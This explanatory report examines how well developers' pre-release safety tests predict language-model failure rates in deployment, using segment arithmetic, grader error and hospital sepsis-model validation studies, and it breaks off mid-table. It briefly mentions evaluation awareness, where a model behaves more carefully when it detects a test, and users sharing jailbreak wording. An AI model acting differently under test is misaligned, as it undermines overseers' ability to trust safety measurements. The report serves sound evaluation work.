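# How far developers' safety tests predict the behaviour of AI models in deployment, across users, settings and languages

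## What a safety test measures and what a deployer needs to know

A pre-release safety evaluation is a test that a developer runs on an AI model before releasing it, to measure how often the model's responses break a stated safety rule. The models here are large language models, which reply to text with text and run products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer may test whether its model gives instructions for making a weapon, encourages a user who talks about suicide, or offers medical advice that could injure someone who followed it. Developers publish many of these results, and other organisations, called deployers, rely on them when they use the model on a health advice line, in a bank or in a school. The people a deployer serves, with their languages, their requests and the settings of the product they use, make up its deployment population.

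The developer tested the model on prompts it chose, but the deployer's users will write different ones. Transfer is the extent to which the test result still holds for those prompts. Medical researchers have dealt with the same question for longer, in software that predicts illness, and some of the vocabulary below comes from their work.

The developer assembles a set of prompts (a prompt is the text, or the whole conversation so far, that goes into the model), collects the model's responses, and has a grader decide whether each response breaks the rule. The failure rate is the share that do, so 14 bad responses to 1,000 prompts give a rate of 1.4%. Human graders are slow, so developers often use a second language model, called a model grader, but model graders make mistakes. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls for evaluators to check automated scores against human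 judgements on a representative sample. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Kenya. It mainly covers tests of what a model can do, and leaves out tests of how a model tends to behave and attempts to break its safeguards, which make up most of a safety test.

According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, developers across the industry usually test models on a mix of synthetic, handwritten and real user prompts, which they pick because they are difficult, severe or adversarial. Developers want to learn both how safely the model behaves in situations that almost never occur and which misbehaviours will occur in use, and how often. A set of prompts that is good for the first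 purpose can be quite bad for the second.

*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) offers a template in which any evaluation measures the amount of some concept in instances from a population. For a safety test, the amount is a rate, the concept might be "dangerous health advice", and the instances are responses. Readers tend to fill in the population themselves, usually with their own users. In *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, Binette and Reiter (2024) borrow a remedy from the rules for clinical trials. Before computing anything, evaluators should state the population, how the data were collected, how messy cases were handled, the metric, and how many measurements will be combined into one number.

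### Three claims a reader may draw from a result

Suppose a developer reports that its model failed on 1.4% of test prompts. A reader might conclude that the model is safer than a competitor that failed on 2.1%, that about 1.4% of responses to real users will be unsafe, or that the developer has found every serious way in which the model fails. Each conclusion needs a different kind of evidence, but people move from one to another without noticing.

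"Model A is safer than model B" is the easiest claim for a test to support. Both models must face the same prompts and the same grader, but the prompts don't have to resemble ordinary use. If both models fail five times as often in the test as in ordinary use, their ranking stays the same. But when the models fail on different kinds of prompts, the ranking can depend on the mix. Binette and Reiter give an example from a test of whether models follow formatting instructions. Llama 2 7b, a small model from Meta, succeeded on 88% of the easy questions and 36% of the hard ones, while Mistral 7b, a rival of the same size, managed 80% and 45%. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, they score almost the same, at 62% and 62.5%. Llama leads if easy questions make up more than about 53% of the mix, and Mistral leads below that. These are old models and the task has nothing to do with safety,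 but the arithmetic applies to any two models that fail on different kinds of prompts.

One model can also outscore another by luck. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates a model's accuracy on a test's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the fixed questions but show no significant difference on the wider range. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

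The claim "The failure rate in use will be about 1.4%" is much harder to support. The prompts have to be a fair sample of what the deployment population will send, the model has to run as it will in the product, and the grader has to identify failures correctly. A stress test deliberately uses hard prompts instead of a fair sample, which raises the measured failure rate relative to the real one. Languages and topics missing from the test can lower it, and so can evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, if the model behaves better when it can tell. The result is therefore not necessarily a worst case, and the number alone doesn't show whether it is above or below the real rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict behaviour in the real world, and OpenAI has since checked some of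 its own forecasts against production traffic, the real conversations that users have with a released model.

A fair sample is not much help in showing that no serious type of failure has been missed. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 representative prompts has a 37% chance of never producing it, but an advice line with 10,000 conversations a day would meet it about ten times daily. Rarer failures are even harder to catch. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear among a million simulated ones (the chance that it does is about one in ten). Stress tests are useful because they search for failures with prompts that make trouble likely. But how much reassurance an unsuccessful search gives depends on how well the testers imagined what could go wrong. They will miss things because,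 according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these models have too many different uses for anyone to design tests for all the ways they might go wrong. A deployer can ask for an account of who looked, where and for how long.

Most of what follows concerns the claim about rates, because a deployer needs a rate to decide anything and because arithmetic can do more to correct this claim than the others.

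### The segment formula

Split the traffic of a deployment into segments, groups of requests that are alike enough (in language, topic or type of user) to have roughly one failure rate each. Then

deployment failure rate = the sum, over all segments, of (share of traffic × failure rate in that segment).

The same formula gives the developer's figure, with the test's shares in place of the deployment's. For example, a hypothetical service answers health questions in English and in Hausa, a language of northern Nigeria and Niger. Most of its users write in Hausa, but the developer's test set is mostly English.

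| Segment | Share of test set | Share of deployment | Failure rate on test prompts | Failure rate on real requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 30% | 1% | 1% |
| Hausa | 10% | 70% | 5% | 8% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 1.4% | 5.9% |

The developer reports an overall failure rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%. With the same model and the same failure rate in each language, but with the service's language shares, the overall rate is 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 5% = 3.8%. The rate is higher because the model's weaker language has a 70% share in the service, compared with 10% in the test.

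The real Hausa requests may also differ from the Hausa prompts in the test. The developer may have translated its prompts from tidy English, while real users mix languages, spell words as they speak them and ask about remedies unknown to the people who wrote the test. If the model fails on 8% of the real Hausa requests, the service's failure rate is 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 8% = 5.9%. Of the 4.5 percentage points separating this from the reported rate, 2.4 come from the prompt mix and 2.1 from the model's higher failure rate on real Hausa requests.

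That split depends on the order of the steps. If the Hausa failure rate rises to 8% first, while Hausa still makes up a tenth of the prompts, the change in behaviour accounts for only 0.3 points and the change in mix for the other 4.2. Changing the mix first is a convention, but a useful one, because a deployer can calculate that step from its own traffic shares and the developer's failure rate for each language. It needs new data to calculate the behaviour step, which brings the total to 5.9%. If the developer publishes only the total of 1.4%, the deployer can't calculate either step.

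The general version has one more term, for mistakes in grading. For each segment, let t be its share of the test and d its share of the deployment. Let r be the failure rate that the developer reports, f the rate that a perfect grader would have found on the same responses, and g the true rate on real requests. The gap is the sum of d × g minus the sum of t × r. Add and subtract d × r and d × f, regroup, and the result is

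gap = Σ (d − t) × r + Σ d × (f − r) + Σ d × (g − f),

where Σ means "add up over all segments". The term with (d − t) is the effect of a different prompt mix, the term with (f − r) is the effect of measurement, and the term with (g − f) is the effect of different behaviour within a segment. In the table the grader is perfect, so the measurement term is zero.

The mix of languages can also change which model has the lower failure rate. A competitor that fails on 2% of English prompts and 3% of Hausa ones would fail on 2.1% of the developer's mix, compared with 1.4% for the first model, but on 2.7% of the service's mix, compared with 3.8% for the first model.

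A confidence interval would not have revealed the problem. If the test had 1,000 prompts, the usual 95% interval around 1.4% runs from roughly 0.8% to 2.3%, well below both 3.8% and 5.9%. The interval accounts only for chance in which prompts were drawn from the test's pool, and the service draws from a different pool. The Hausa part of the test was also too small to give a precise estimate. Its 5 failures in 100 prompts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%, so the developer's own data could not have distinguished 5% from 8%. Even the correct average fits neither group of users, since English speakers using this service get an unsafe response 1% of the time and Hausa speakers 8%.

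### Measurement, and some terms from medicine

A grader works like a diagnostic test. It labels each response safe or unsafe, and it mislabels some responses of each kind. Medical researchers measure the two kinds of error separately.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test catches. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates both with a study of 2,162 men who had a biopsy for prostate cancer. A measure based on a blood test and an ultrasound scan flagged 489 of the 499 men who had clinically significant cancer, a sensitivity of 98%. It cleared only 263 of the 1,663 who did not, a specificity of 16%. Lowering the threshold for a positive result raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, because the test catches more cancers but also wrongly flags more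 healthy men.

For a grader, then,

reported failure rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

In the Hausa example, the grader might read Hausa poorly and catch only 62.5% of the unsafe responses, while raising no false alarms. If the true failure rate on the test prompts is 8%, the developer will then report 5%. Real users will meet the 8% rate shown in the table, even though the model behaves the same with them as it did in the test. In this case, the 2.1 points come from measurement error. The two situations look identical from the outside, and only a competent Hausa speaker who rereads the test responses can tell them apart.

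False alarms also matter, because they can outnumber real cases when prevalence, the share of a population that has the condition, is low. In the biopsy study, prevalence was 499 in 2,162, or 23%. Among a model's responses, the prevalence of unsafe ones is the true failure rate, which is usually low. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* gives the example of a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. 82% of its positive results are correct when half the population is ill, but only 19% are when 5% is ill. The same arithmetic applies to graders. If 14 in 1,000 responses are unsafe, a grader that correctly clears 98% of the safe ones still raises about 20 false alarms, which is more than the number of real failures.

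A grader can also apply its rule consistently but lack a relevant fact about the user. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a model grader score the same health and money advice twice, once for a generic user and once with a description of a particular user. For highly vulnerable users, the score fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") on a seven-point scale. The researchers did not formally validate their grader against human experts, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

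The same problems arise with clinical software. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* gives three reasons why a good result in one place does not establish that the software will work well in another: patient populations vary, measurement procedures vary, and both change over time. Change over time also affects the segment formula, since a service's traffic shares may differ between March and October.

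Many medical models give each patient a risk score. The standard measure of how well these scores sort patients is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose there are 100 pairs of patients, and in each pair one patient develops sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the other doesn't. A model with an AUROC of 0.65 would give the higher score to the patient who develops sepsis in about 65 of the pairs. Random guessing would pick that patient in about 50 pairs, and a perfect model would in all 100.

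External validation means testing a finished model on data from a place that took no part in building it. It is called local validation when the organisation that will use the model runs or commissions the test on its own population. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, call external validation important but often neglected. Its results can differ considerably from the developer's. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the outside studies and found an AUROC of 0.65.

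## What happened when diagnostic models moved to new hospitals

The sepsis model is one of seven Epic tools that Patel and colleagues reviewed. They compared the results of 22 outside studies, covering more than 2.3 million patients, with the figures in Epic's documentation. Epic trains these tools on data from a small number of hospitals and offers them to its customers. A hospital that adopts one is in much the same position as an organisation reading a developer's safety report, because Epic tested the model on one group of people and the hospital will use it on another.

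The table shows Epic's AUROC for six of the tools, and the pooled, lowest and highest results from the outside studies. Epic gave no figure for the seventh, which predicts whether an emergency patient will need a hospital bed.

| What the tool predicts | Epic's AUROC | Pooled outside AUROC | Range of outside results | Number of outside results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 | 11 |
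| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 | 2 |
| End of life | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 | 3 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 | 7 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 | 15 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1 |

Three of the tools lost more than 0.10 and the other three lost 0.03 or less. A hospital could not have predicted from Epic's figures which tools would lose more. The end-of-life index did much worse elsewhere, although the 95% confidence interval around Epic's result was only 0.89 to 0.90. The deterioration index did nearly as well elsewhere, despite a much wider interval of 0.75 to 0.84. As in the Hausa example, a narrow interval showed only that Epic had a precise estimate for its own patients.

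A tool with a good average score can still perform poorly at a single hospital. The deterioration index, which warns that a patient may soon die or need intensive care, scored from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals in one group. The sepsis model scored from 0.54, barely better than a coin toss, to 0.72 across nine hospitals in another. Patel and colleagues also estimated what share of the variation between results was not due to chance (a statistic called I²). This share was at least 93% for every tool with more than one study.

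Some of the low results come from unusual groups of patients. The 0.51 for readmission comes from 467 people who were receiving antibiotics outside hospital, and the 0.63 for deterioration comes from 500 people with COVID-19. Two of the three end-of-life studies included only cancer patients. The third, with 215,731 people aged 65 and over, is probably a fairer test, and its result was 0.82, still 0.07 below Epic's figure. But the true averages could be lower than those in the table, because Patel and colleagues left out studies that reported no AUROC, and researchers may be less likely to publish poor results.

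Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUROCs were 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, while Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86. The first version, which ran in the background on the same visits, scored 0.65 to 0.84. This time Epic's figures were about right, and if anything slightly low.

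But all four health systems had first retrained the model on their own past patients, and Wong and colleagues say they cannot tell how it would have done without this local adjustment. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the unadjusted version in three hospitals around Boston and reported 0.86 by the usual way of counting. The study is a preprint (not yet peer reviewed) and covers only one hospital system, but it suggests that the adjustment was not the only reason for the improvement.

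Even after retraining, hospitals needed different alarm thresholds to catch the same share of septic patients. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and the alarm goes off when the score reaches the threshold. To catch 60% of septic patients, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more cases. With each site using its own threshold, 13% of the patients flagged at Michigan had sepsis, compared with 26% at Oregon Health & Science University.

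### The wider research record

Epic is one company, and its first sepsis model became well known partly because it did badly. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) covers more ground, with 572 studies that used machine learning to predict which intensive-care patients would soon deteriorate. Only 84 (14.7%) included external validation, although the share rose from 7.1% in 2018 to 23.9% in 2022.

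In those tests, the AUROC fell by 0.037 on average, enough to take a model from 0.80 to about 0.76. Individual changes ranged from −0.391 to +0.140. The AUROC fell by more than 0.05 in about half of the studies and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. There is no obvious reason for a model to improve at a new hospital. Rockenschaub and colleagues take the gains as a sign that the new patients differed from the old ones, which would mean the AUROCs from the original and new hospitals are not really comparable.

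The first version of Epic's sepsis model lost between 0.11 and 0.18, three to five times the average in this literature. One reason may be that the research tests were not very demanding. In 83% of the 84 studies, researchers used one or both of two public American datasets, and the more popular one, MIMIC, comes from a single hospital. Researchers who plan an outside test from the start may also build more robust models, so the models in the other 488 studies could lose more.

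The AUROC may also understate how much usefulness a model loses after a move. Rockenschaub and colleagues describe a 2019 competition to predict sepsis, whose organisers gave credit for timely warnings, from 12 hours before onset to 3 hours after. When the models moved to a new hospital, their AUROC fell only mildly, but by the competition's measure they scored worse than making no predictions. An AUROC change of −0.037 can therefore leave a model nearly as useful as before or make it useless, depending on what it is used for.

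Models that read medical scans show a similar pattern. Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, could compare results from where a model was developed with results from elsewhere in 77 studies from 2015 to 2019. Performance elsewhere was 6% lower on average, ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. A newer review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), found a median fall of about 0.03 in the area under the curve, based on only six studies.

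### Why the same model does better in some places

Patel and colleagues list several possible explanations for the losses but don't work out how much each contributed. Other studies isolate some of the causes, but rarely all of them in the same hospital.

A model's AUROC depends partly on the patients, because septic patients are easy to rank above the others when the two groups look very different. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in Massachusetts. The model's AUROC was 0.89 over all visits but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. In about two thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. The model could easily rank most of them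 low, which raised the overall AUROC.

So a hospital can get a higher AUROC by including more people who are obviously not very ill. This probably explains part of the difference between the sepsis studies. Wong and colleagues included emergency visits, and even the old version reached 0.84 at one site. The sites in Patel and colleagues' review tested the old version on hospital admissions, where it never exceeded 0.72.

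The first version of the Epic sepsis model did worse in hospitals that had more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, a summary of the nine-hospital study. Very ill patients make sepsis harder to predict because someone with advanced cancer, for example, may have abnormal blood results with or without it. The variables associated with sepsis can also differ between services within a hospital. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, a study of one hospital, 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% did in intensive care. Some of that gap may reflect how many patients each service had, since smaller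 groups yield fewer significant results. Still, only lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen) had a consistent association with sepsis in all nine services.

**Prevalence.** As with any diagnostic test, the share of the model's alerts that are correct depends on prevalence, even if its AUROC, sensitivity and specificity stay the same:

share of alerts that are correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

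In one study at the University of Michigan, the first version of the sepsis model had a sensitivity of 0.33 and a specificity of 0.83, and 6.6% of patients developed sepsis. The table applies that sensitivity and specificity to 10,000 patients at three levels of prevalence.

| Prevalence of sepsis | Patients with sepsis | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
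| 2% | 200 | 66 | 1,666 | 4% |
| 6.6% | 660 | 218 | 1,588 | 12% |
| 12% | 1,200 | 396 | 1,496 | 21% |

The total number of alerts hardly changes with prevalence. Nurses would answer about 1,730 alerts in the hospital with 2% prevalence and about 1,890 in the hospital with 12%, but the alerts in the first hospital would identify one sixth as many septic patients. A second Michigan study used the same model setting when prevalence was 4.9%, and only 8% of alerts were correct. The formula gives 9% at that prevalence, so prevalence alone could explain most of the difference between the two Michigan results.

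The last row's figure of 21% correct alerts is probably too high, because it assumes that the model distinguishes septic patients from others equally well everywhere. In the two real hospitals with about 12% prevalence, its AUROC was only 0.54 and 0.56. If the scores of septic patients and of other patients each follow a bell curve of the same width, an AUROC of 0.54 with the same false-alarm rate implies a sensitivity of about 21%. (For the Michigan study, with an AUROC of 0.63, this assumption gives 31%, close to the 33% that the researchers measured.) About 14% of alerts would then be correct, compared with 12% if patients were picked at random. Higher prevalence should have made the alerts more reliable, but patients were also harder to tell apart in the hospitals with more sepsis.

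**Equipment and records.** A model can use only what the hospital's machines and staff put into the record. Before Dutta and colleagues could run the sepsis model, they had to match each input to a local equivalent and decide what an empty entry meant. They treated a blank under oxygen delivery as a patient breathing ordinary air. That seems sensible, but on a ward where nurses often leave the entry blank, it would make patients on oxygen appear healthier than they are. Of the 84 intensive-care studies that included an outside test, 22 did not report how the researchers had handled missing values.

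How quickly the laboratory returns blood counts also matters. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the second version's unreliable scores in the first hour of a visit unless the patient already has a blood count. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who became septic in that first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 9.8% of septic cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan, so Michigan's AUROC of 0.82 excludes nearly a third of its septic patients. When the model catches 60% of the remaining cases, it catches about 54% of all cases at Emory and 42% at Michigan.

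Differences between scanners are an obvious possible explanation for why results on scans varied between hospitals. Some researchers whose studies were included in Suleman and colleagues' review thought that different scanner makers had affected their results, but the review has no consistent measurements of this. In one study of brain scans from people with multiple sclerosis, a model scored 0.836 at outside hospitals, while another that had also trained on artificially generated examples scored 0.933. The greater variety in the training images seems to have made up for some of the unidentified differences between hospitals.

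**Outcome definitions.** Two hospitals can report different results because they disagree about who had sepsis. Dutta and colleagues compared the same model's scores, for the same patients, with three official definitions:

- the one that Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, uses to judge hospital quality, which gave 2,366 cases and an AUROC of 0.94;
- the one that most researchers use, which gave 5,832 cases and 0.89;
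- the one that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses to track sepsis nationally, which gave 3,881 cases and 0.85.

So changing the definition, with the same model and patients, moved the AUROC by as much as 0.09, more than twice the average loss in the intensive-care literature. This sensitivity to the definition also makes the dispute over Epic's first version harder to judge. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reported that Epic disputed the Michigan results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive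 model*, say that Epic's original definition relied on lactic acid values. Either way, part of the fall from 0.76–0.83 to 0.65 may come from testing the model against a different definition of sepsis.

Measured accuracy also depends on whether researchers evaluate one score per patient or predictions throughout the stay. The sepsis model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a long stay yields hundreds of predictions, which most researchers reduce to one number per patient. Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest score of the whole stay for patients who didn't develop it. This gave the AUROC of 0.86. When they checked the predictions hour by hour to see whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62.

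They argue that the per-patient method makes the model look better than it is, because it ignores false alarms that came too early in patients who later developed sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tended to go home quickly, after a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for the others, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them. There were about 6 false alerts for every true one by the per-patient count and 24 by the hourly count. A weakness of the hourly method is that its results depend on the time window researchers choose. Ostermayer and colleagues studied the first version of the model in two county emergency departments in Houston. They found that it caught 14.7% of cases if sepsis had to follow within six hours of the alert, and 41.5% if it could occur at any time in the stay.

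**Learned shortcuts.** A model may rely on a pattern that predicts the outcome in its training data but has little to do with the disease. The first version of the sepsis model used antibiotic prescriptions as an input. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a prescription is a good sign of sepsis, but a warning that follows it is of little use to the doctor who wrote it. The pattern also depends on how quickly and how often a hospital's doctors prescribe. Wong and colleagues name this input as one likely reason for the model's poor results. In Houston, half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

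Researchers can check whether a model depends on doctors' suspicions by counting only the predictions it made before the doctors acted. Dutta and colleagues did this for the second version. Its AUROC under the research definition did not fall when they counted only predictions made before the order for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it dropped to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first order for a lactate test. Wong and colleagues ran a similar check on lactate orders and found that the AUROC fell by no more than 0.02 at any site. The second version seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions than the first, but how much less may vary between hospitals.

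Shortcuts in scans can be harder to notice. Suleman and colleagues cite Yang and others, who found that AI models can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, and that models which relied on such demographic cues did worse in new settings. A radiologist looking at the X-ray would not know that the model was using these cues.

**Workflow.** An alert has to reach someone who can act on it. In the Houston hospitals, alerts appeared only when staff opened the patient's chart. Many hospitals also let staff silence repeated alerts, which is understandable when most are false. Tuttle and colleagues simulated a rule that muted further alerts for eight hours after each one, and the hourly AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Their explanation is that patients who develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm, and the mute then hides a later, useful alert.

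Staff can affect the measurements too. Doctors who get an alert may order cultures and antibiotics, and because these orders are part of the research definition of sepsis, the alert can help create the case it predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, since the alerts were live during their study. But the effect may have been small, because they found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. Dutta and colleagues and Tuttle and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model with its scores hidden from staff.

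### How far the comparison with language models holds

Most of these causes have a counterpart in the deployment of language models. The closest match is between case mix and prompt mix. Counting many healthy emergency visitors gives a hospital a misleadingly high AUROC, just as including many harmless requests in a test set gives a misleadingly low failure rate.

Prevalence affects both model graders and any filter that flags unsafe conversations for human review. If a filter catches 90% of unsafe conversations and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, about 48% of its flags will be correct where 1 conversation in 100 is unsafe, but only about 8% where 1 in 1,000 is. Reviewers may well start to ignore the flags, as nurses do with alarms that are often false.

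A language model's inputs depend on the deployer's system prompt (standing instructions placed before every conversation) and on tools such as a search engine or a database of documents, much as a diagnostic model's inputs depend on a hospital's scanners and laboratory systems. These change the model's input even when users ask the same question. Like leaving the blood count out of a diagnostic model's data, testing a language model without the deployer's documents means testing it on different inputs from those it receives in deployment.

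Grading rules play the same role in safety tests as the outcome definition does in tests of diagnostic models. A developer might count a response as unsafe only if it recommends something dangerous, while a health service might also count one that fails to send the user to a doctor. Kempermann and colleagues saw a difference of this kind when scores dropped after their grader was told who the user was. Results also depend on whether failures are counted per response or per conversation. A model that fails in 1% of responses, independently each time, will fail at least once in about 18% of conversations with 20 responses. A deployer could easily compare one developer's 1% with another's 18% without noticing that the units differ.

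A model might also learn a shortcut, such as refusing requests that contain certain alarming words. It could then pass a test full of such words but fail with users who put the same request in slang. User behaviour also affects outcomes, much as hospital workflow does. Some users check an answer with a professional, some act on it immediately, and some rephrase the question until they get the answer they wanted. A chatbot's advice often goes straight to the person it could harm, whereas a sepsis alert goes to a clinician who can overrule it.

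The comparison is weaker on ground truth. Doctors disagree about how to define sepsis, but they can refer to cultures, organ function and the later course of the illness. No comparable test shows whether a reply to a distressed teenager was safe. Reasonable people can grade the reply differently, so two organisations might measure different failure rates on identical responses without either making a mistake. A hospital can apply an official definition of sepsis, but a deployer will often have to write its own definition of a safe reply.

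Some users of a language model also look for wording that gets past its safeguards and share what works, whereas patients don't try to defeat the sepsis model. The failure rate can then rise after release even if the model, the product and the kinds of request stay the same, and hospital data can't show how fast this happens. Some language models may also recognise a test and respond more carefully during it, which a sepsis model doesn't do.

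Safeguards outside the model can have the opposite effect, making the finished product safer than a test of the bare model suggested. A developer or deployer may block certain requests before they reach the model, check responses before users see them, or suspend abusive accounts. Deliberately hard test prompts can also make a product look less safe than it is in use. A developer's safety figure can therefore err in either direction, whereas Epic's figures erred in the same direction for all six tools in the table, although sometimes by very little.

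Language models might cope better with new places than the hospital models did, because they learn from a vast range of text, while the hospital models were narrow systems that learned from a few hospitals. Radiology offers some support for this. A model trained on scans from several hospitals to find cancer that had spread to the bones was almost as accurate at new hospitals, falling only from 92.3% to 91.1%. But the amount of text varies greatly between languages and communities, so broad training might protect an English-speaking service much better than a Hausa-speaking one, and the medical studies can't show whether it does.

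The medical studies support expecting results to vary between sites, often for reasons that an average hides. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a tool silently on their own patients before letting it influence care, and their reasons apply to language models too. The size of the medical losses does not carry over, because AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients, and a change in it cannot be converted into a number of extra unsafe responses. Even within medicine, the average loss is an unreliable guide. Subtracting the average loss of 0.037 from Epic's figure for readmission gives 0.69, close to the outside average of 0.70. Subtracting it from Epic's figures for sepsis gives 0.72 to 0.79, but the outside average was 0.65.

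## Reading a developer's safety report

To judge a particular language model, a deployer has to begin with what the developer has published about it. Most of this is in a system card (some developers call it a model card), a document that describes the model, the developer's tests and the safeguards around the product. One card may cover dozens of tests with different prompts and settings. A reader should therefore look for seven facts about each test that matters to the deployment:

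1. where the prompts came from;
2. which languages they were in, and how many prompts there were in each;
3. whether the model faced single messages or whole conversations;
4. which system prompt and safeguards were in place;
5. who or what graded the responses, and how anyone checked the grader;
6. how uncertain the result is;
7. whether the model in the test is the one on sale.

Most of the examples below come from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the most capable model the company has broadly released. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), a web page, summarises the system cards of its Claude models, including its leading model, Opus 5.5, and two faster ones, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

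### Where the prompts come from

The Production Benchmarks, OpenAI's main safety test for Astra, consist of conversations that represent difficult cases from production traffic. OpenAI's existing models had come close to the top score on an older set, so the company built this one around requests they were not yet handling well. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, and it gives a similar warning about its tests for users under 18.

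Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5 on 600 single requests about elections, based on patterns in real use. Half were harmful, such as requests to spread false information about how to vote, and half were legitimate. Each request may be realistic, but real users presumably don't send harmful requests half the time.

A high failure rate on hard prompts and a low one in traffic can both be right. If h is the share of traffic that is as hard as the test, the segment formula becomes

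failure rate in traffic = h × (failure rate on hard requests) + (1 − h) × (failure rate on the rest).

If a model fails on 20% of hard requests and 0.01% of the rest, it will fail on about 0.02% of all requests in a general assistant where 1 request in 2,000 is hard. On a crisis line for teenagers where 1 request in 20 is hard, it will fail on about 1%, or fifty times as often. The test on hard prompts measures only the 20% rate. To estimate the overall failure rate in deployment, the deployer also needs the share of its own users' requests that are hard and the failure rate on the remaining requests.

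The conversion doesn't work in the other direction either. If the general assistant fails on 0.02% of requests and 1 in 2,000 requests is hard, its failure rate on the hard ones could be anything from zero to 40%. The formula also assumes that the test prompts are a fair sample of the hard requests in traffic, which is doubtful when a developer picked them because earlier models failed on them. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI therefore compared scores on hard prompts directly with production traffic.

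Picking prompts this way can also distort a comparison between two models, which is normally the claim that a test supports best. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 1,000 of the same 100,000 conversations, with only 400 failures in common. If a developer builds a test from the old model's 1,000 failures, the old model will fail on all of them and the new one on 40%, so the new model will look much safer even though the two fail equally often in use.

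Something similar affects OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's training to refuse. The models that wrote them were instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says it expected its older models to do worse for this reason. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned the attacks, but Astra still had the advantage of facing attacks aimed at its predecessors. A second test gives a fairer comparison because the attacker adapts to each model's answers. Astra did better than the earlier models in that test too.

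### Languages and sample sizes

To use the segment formula, a deployer needs a failure rate for each of its languages. The table shows what the two companies disclose in their descriptions of the tests.

| Tests | Languages of the prompts | Results per language | What the developer reports about real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, main tests on difficult prompts | not stated | not stated | Prompts represent difficult production cases; error rates do not represent average traffic |
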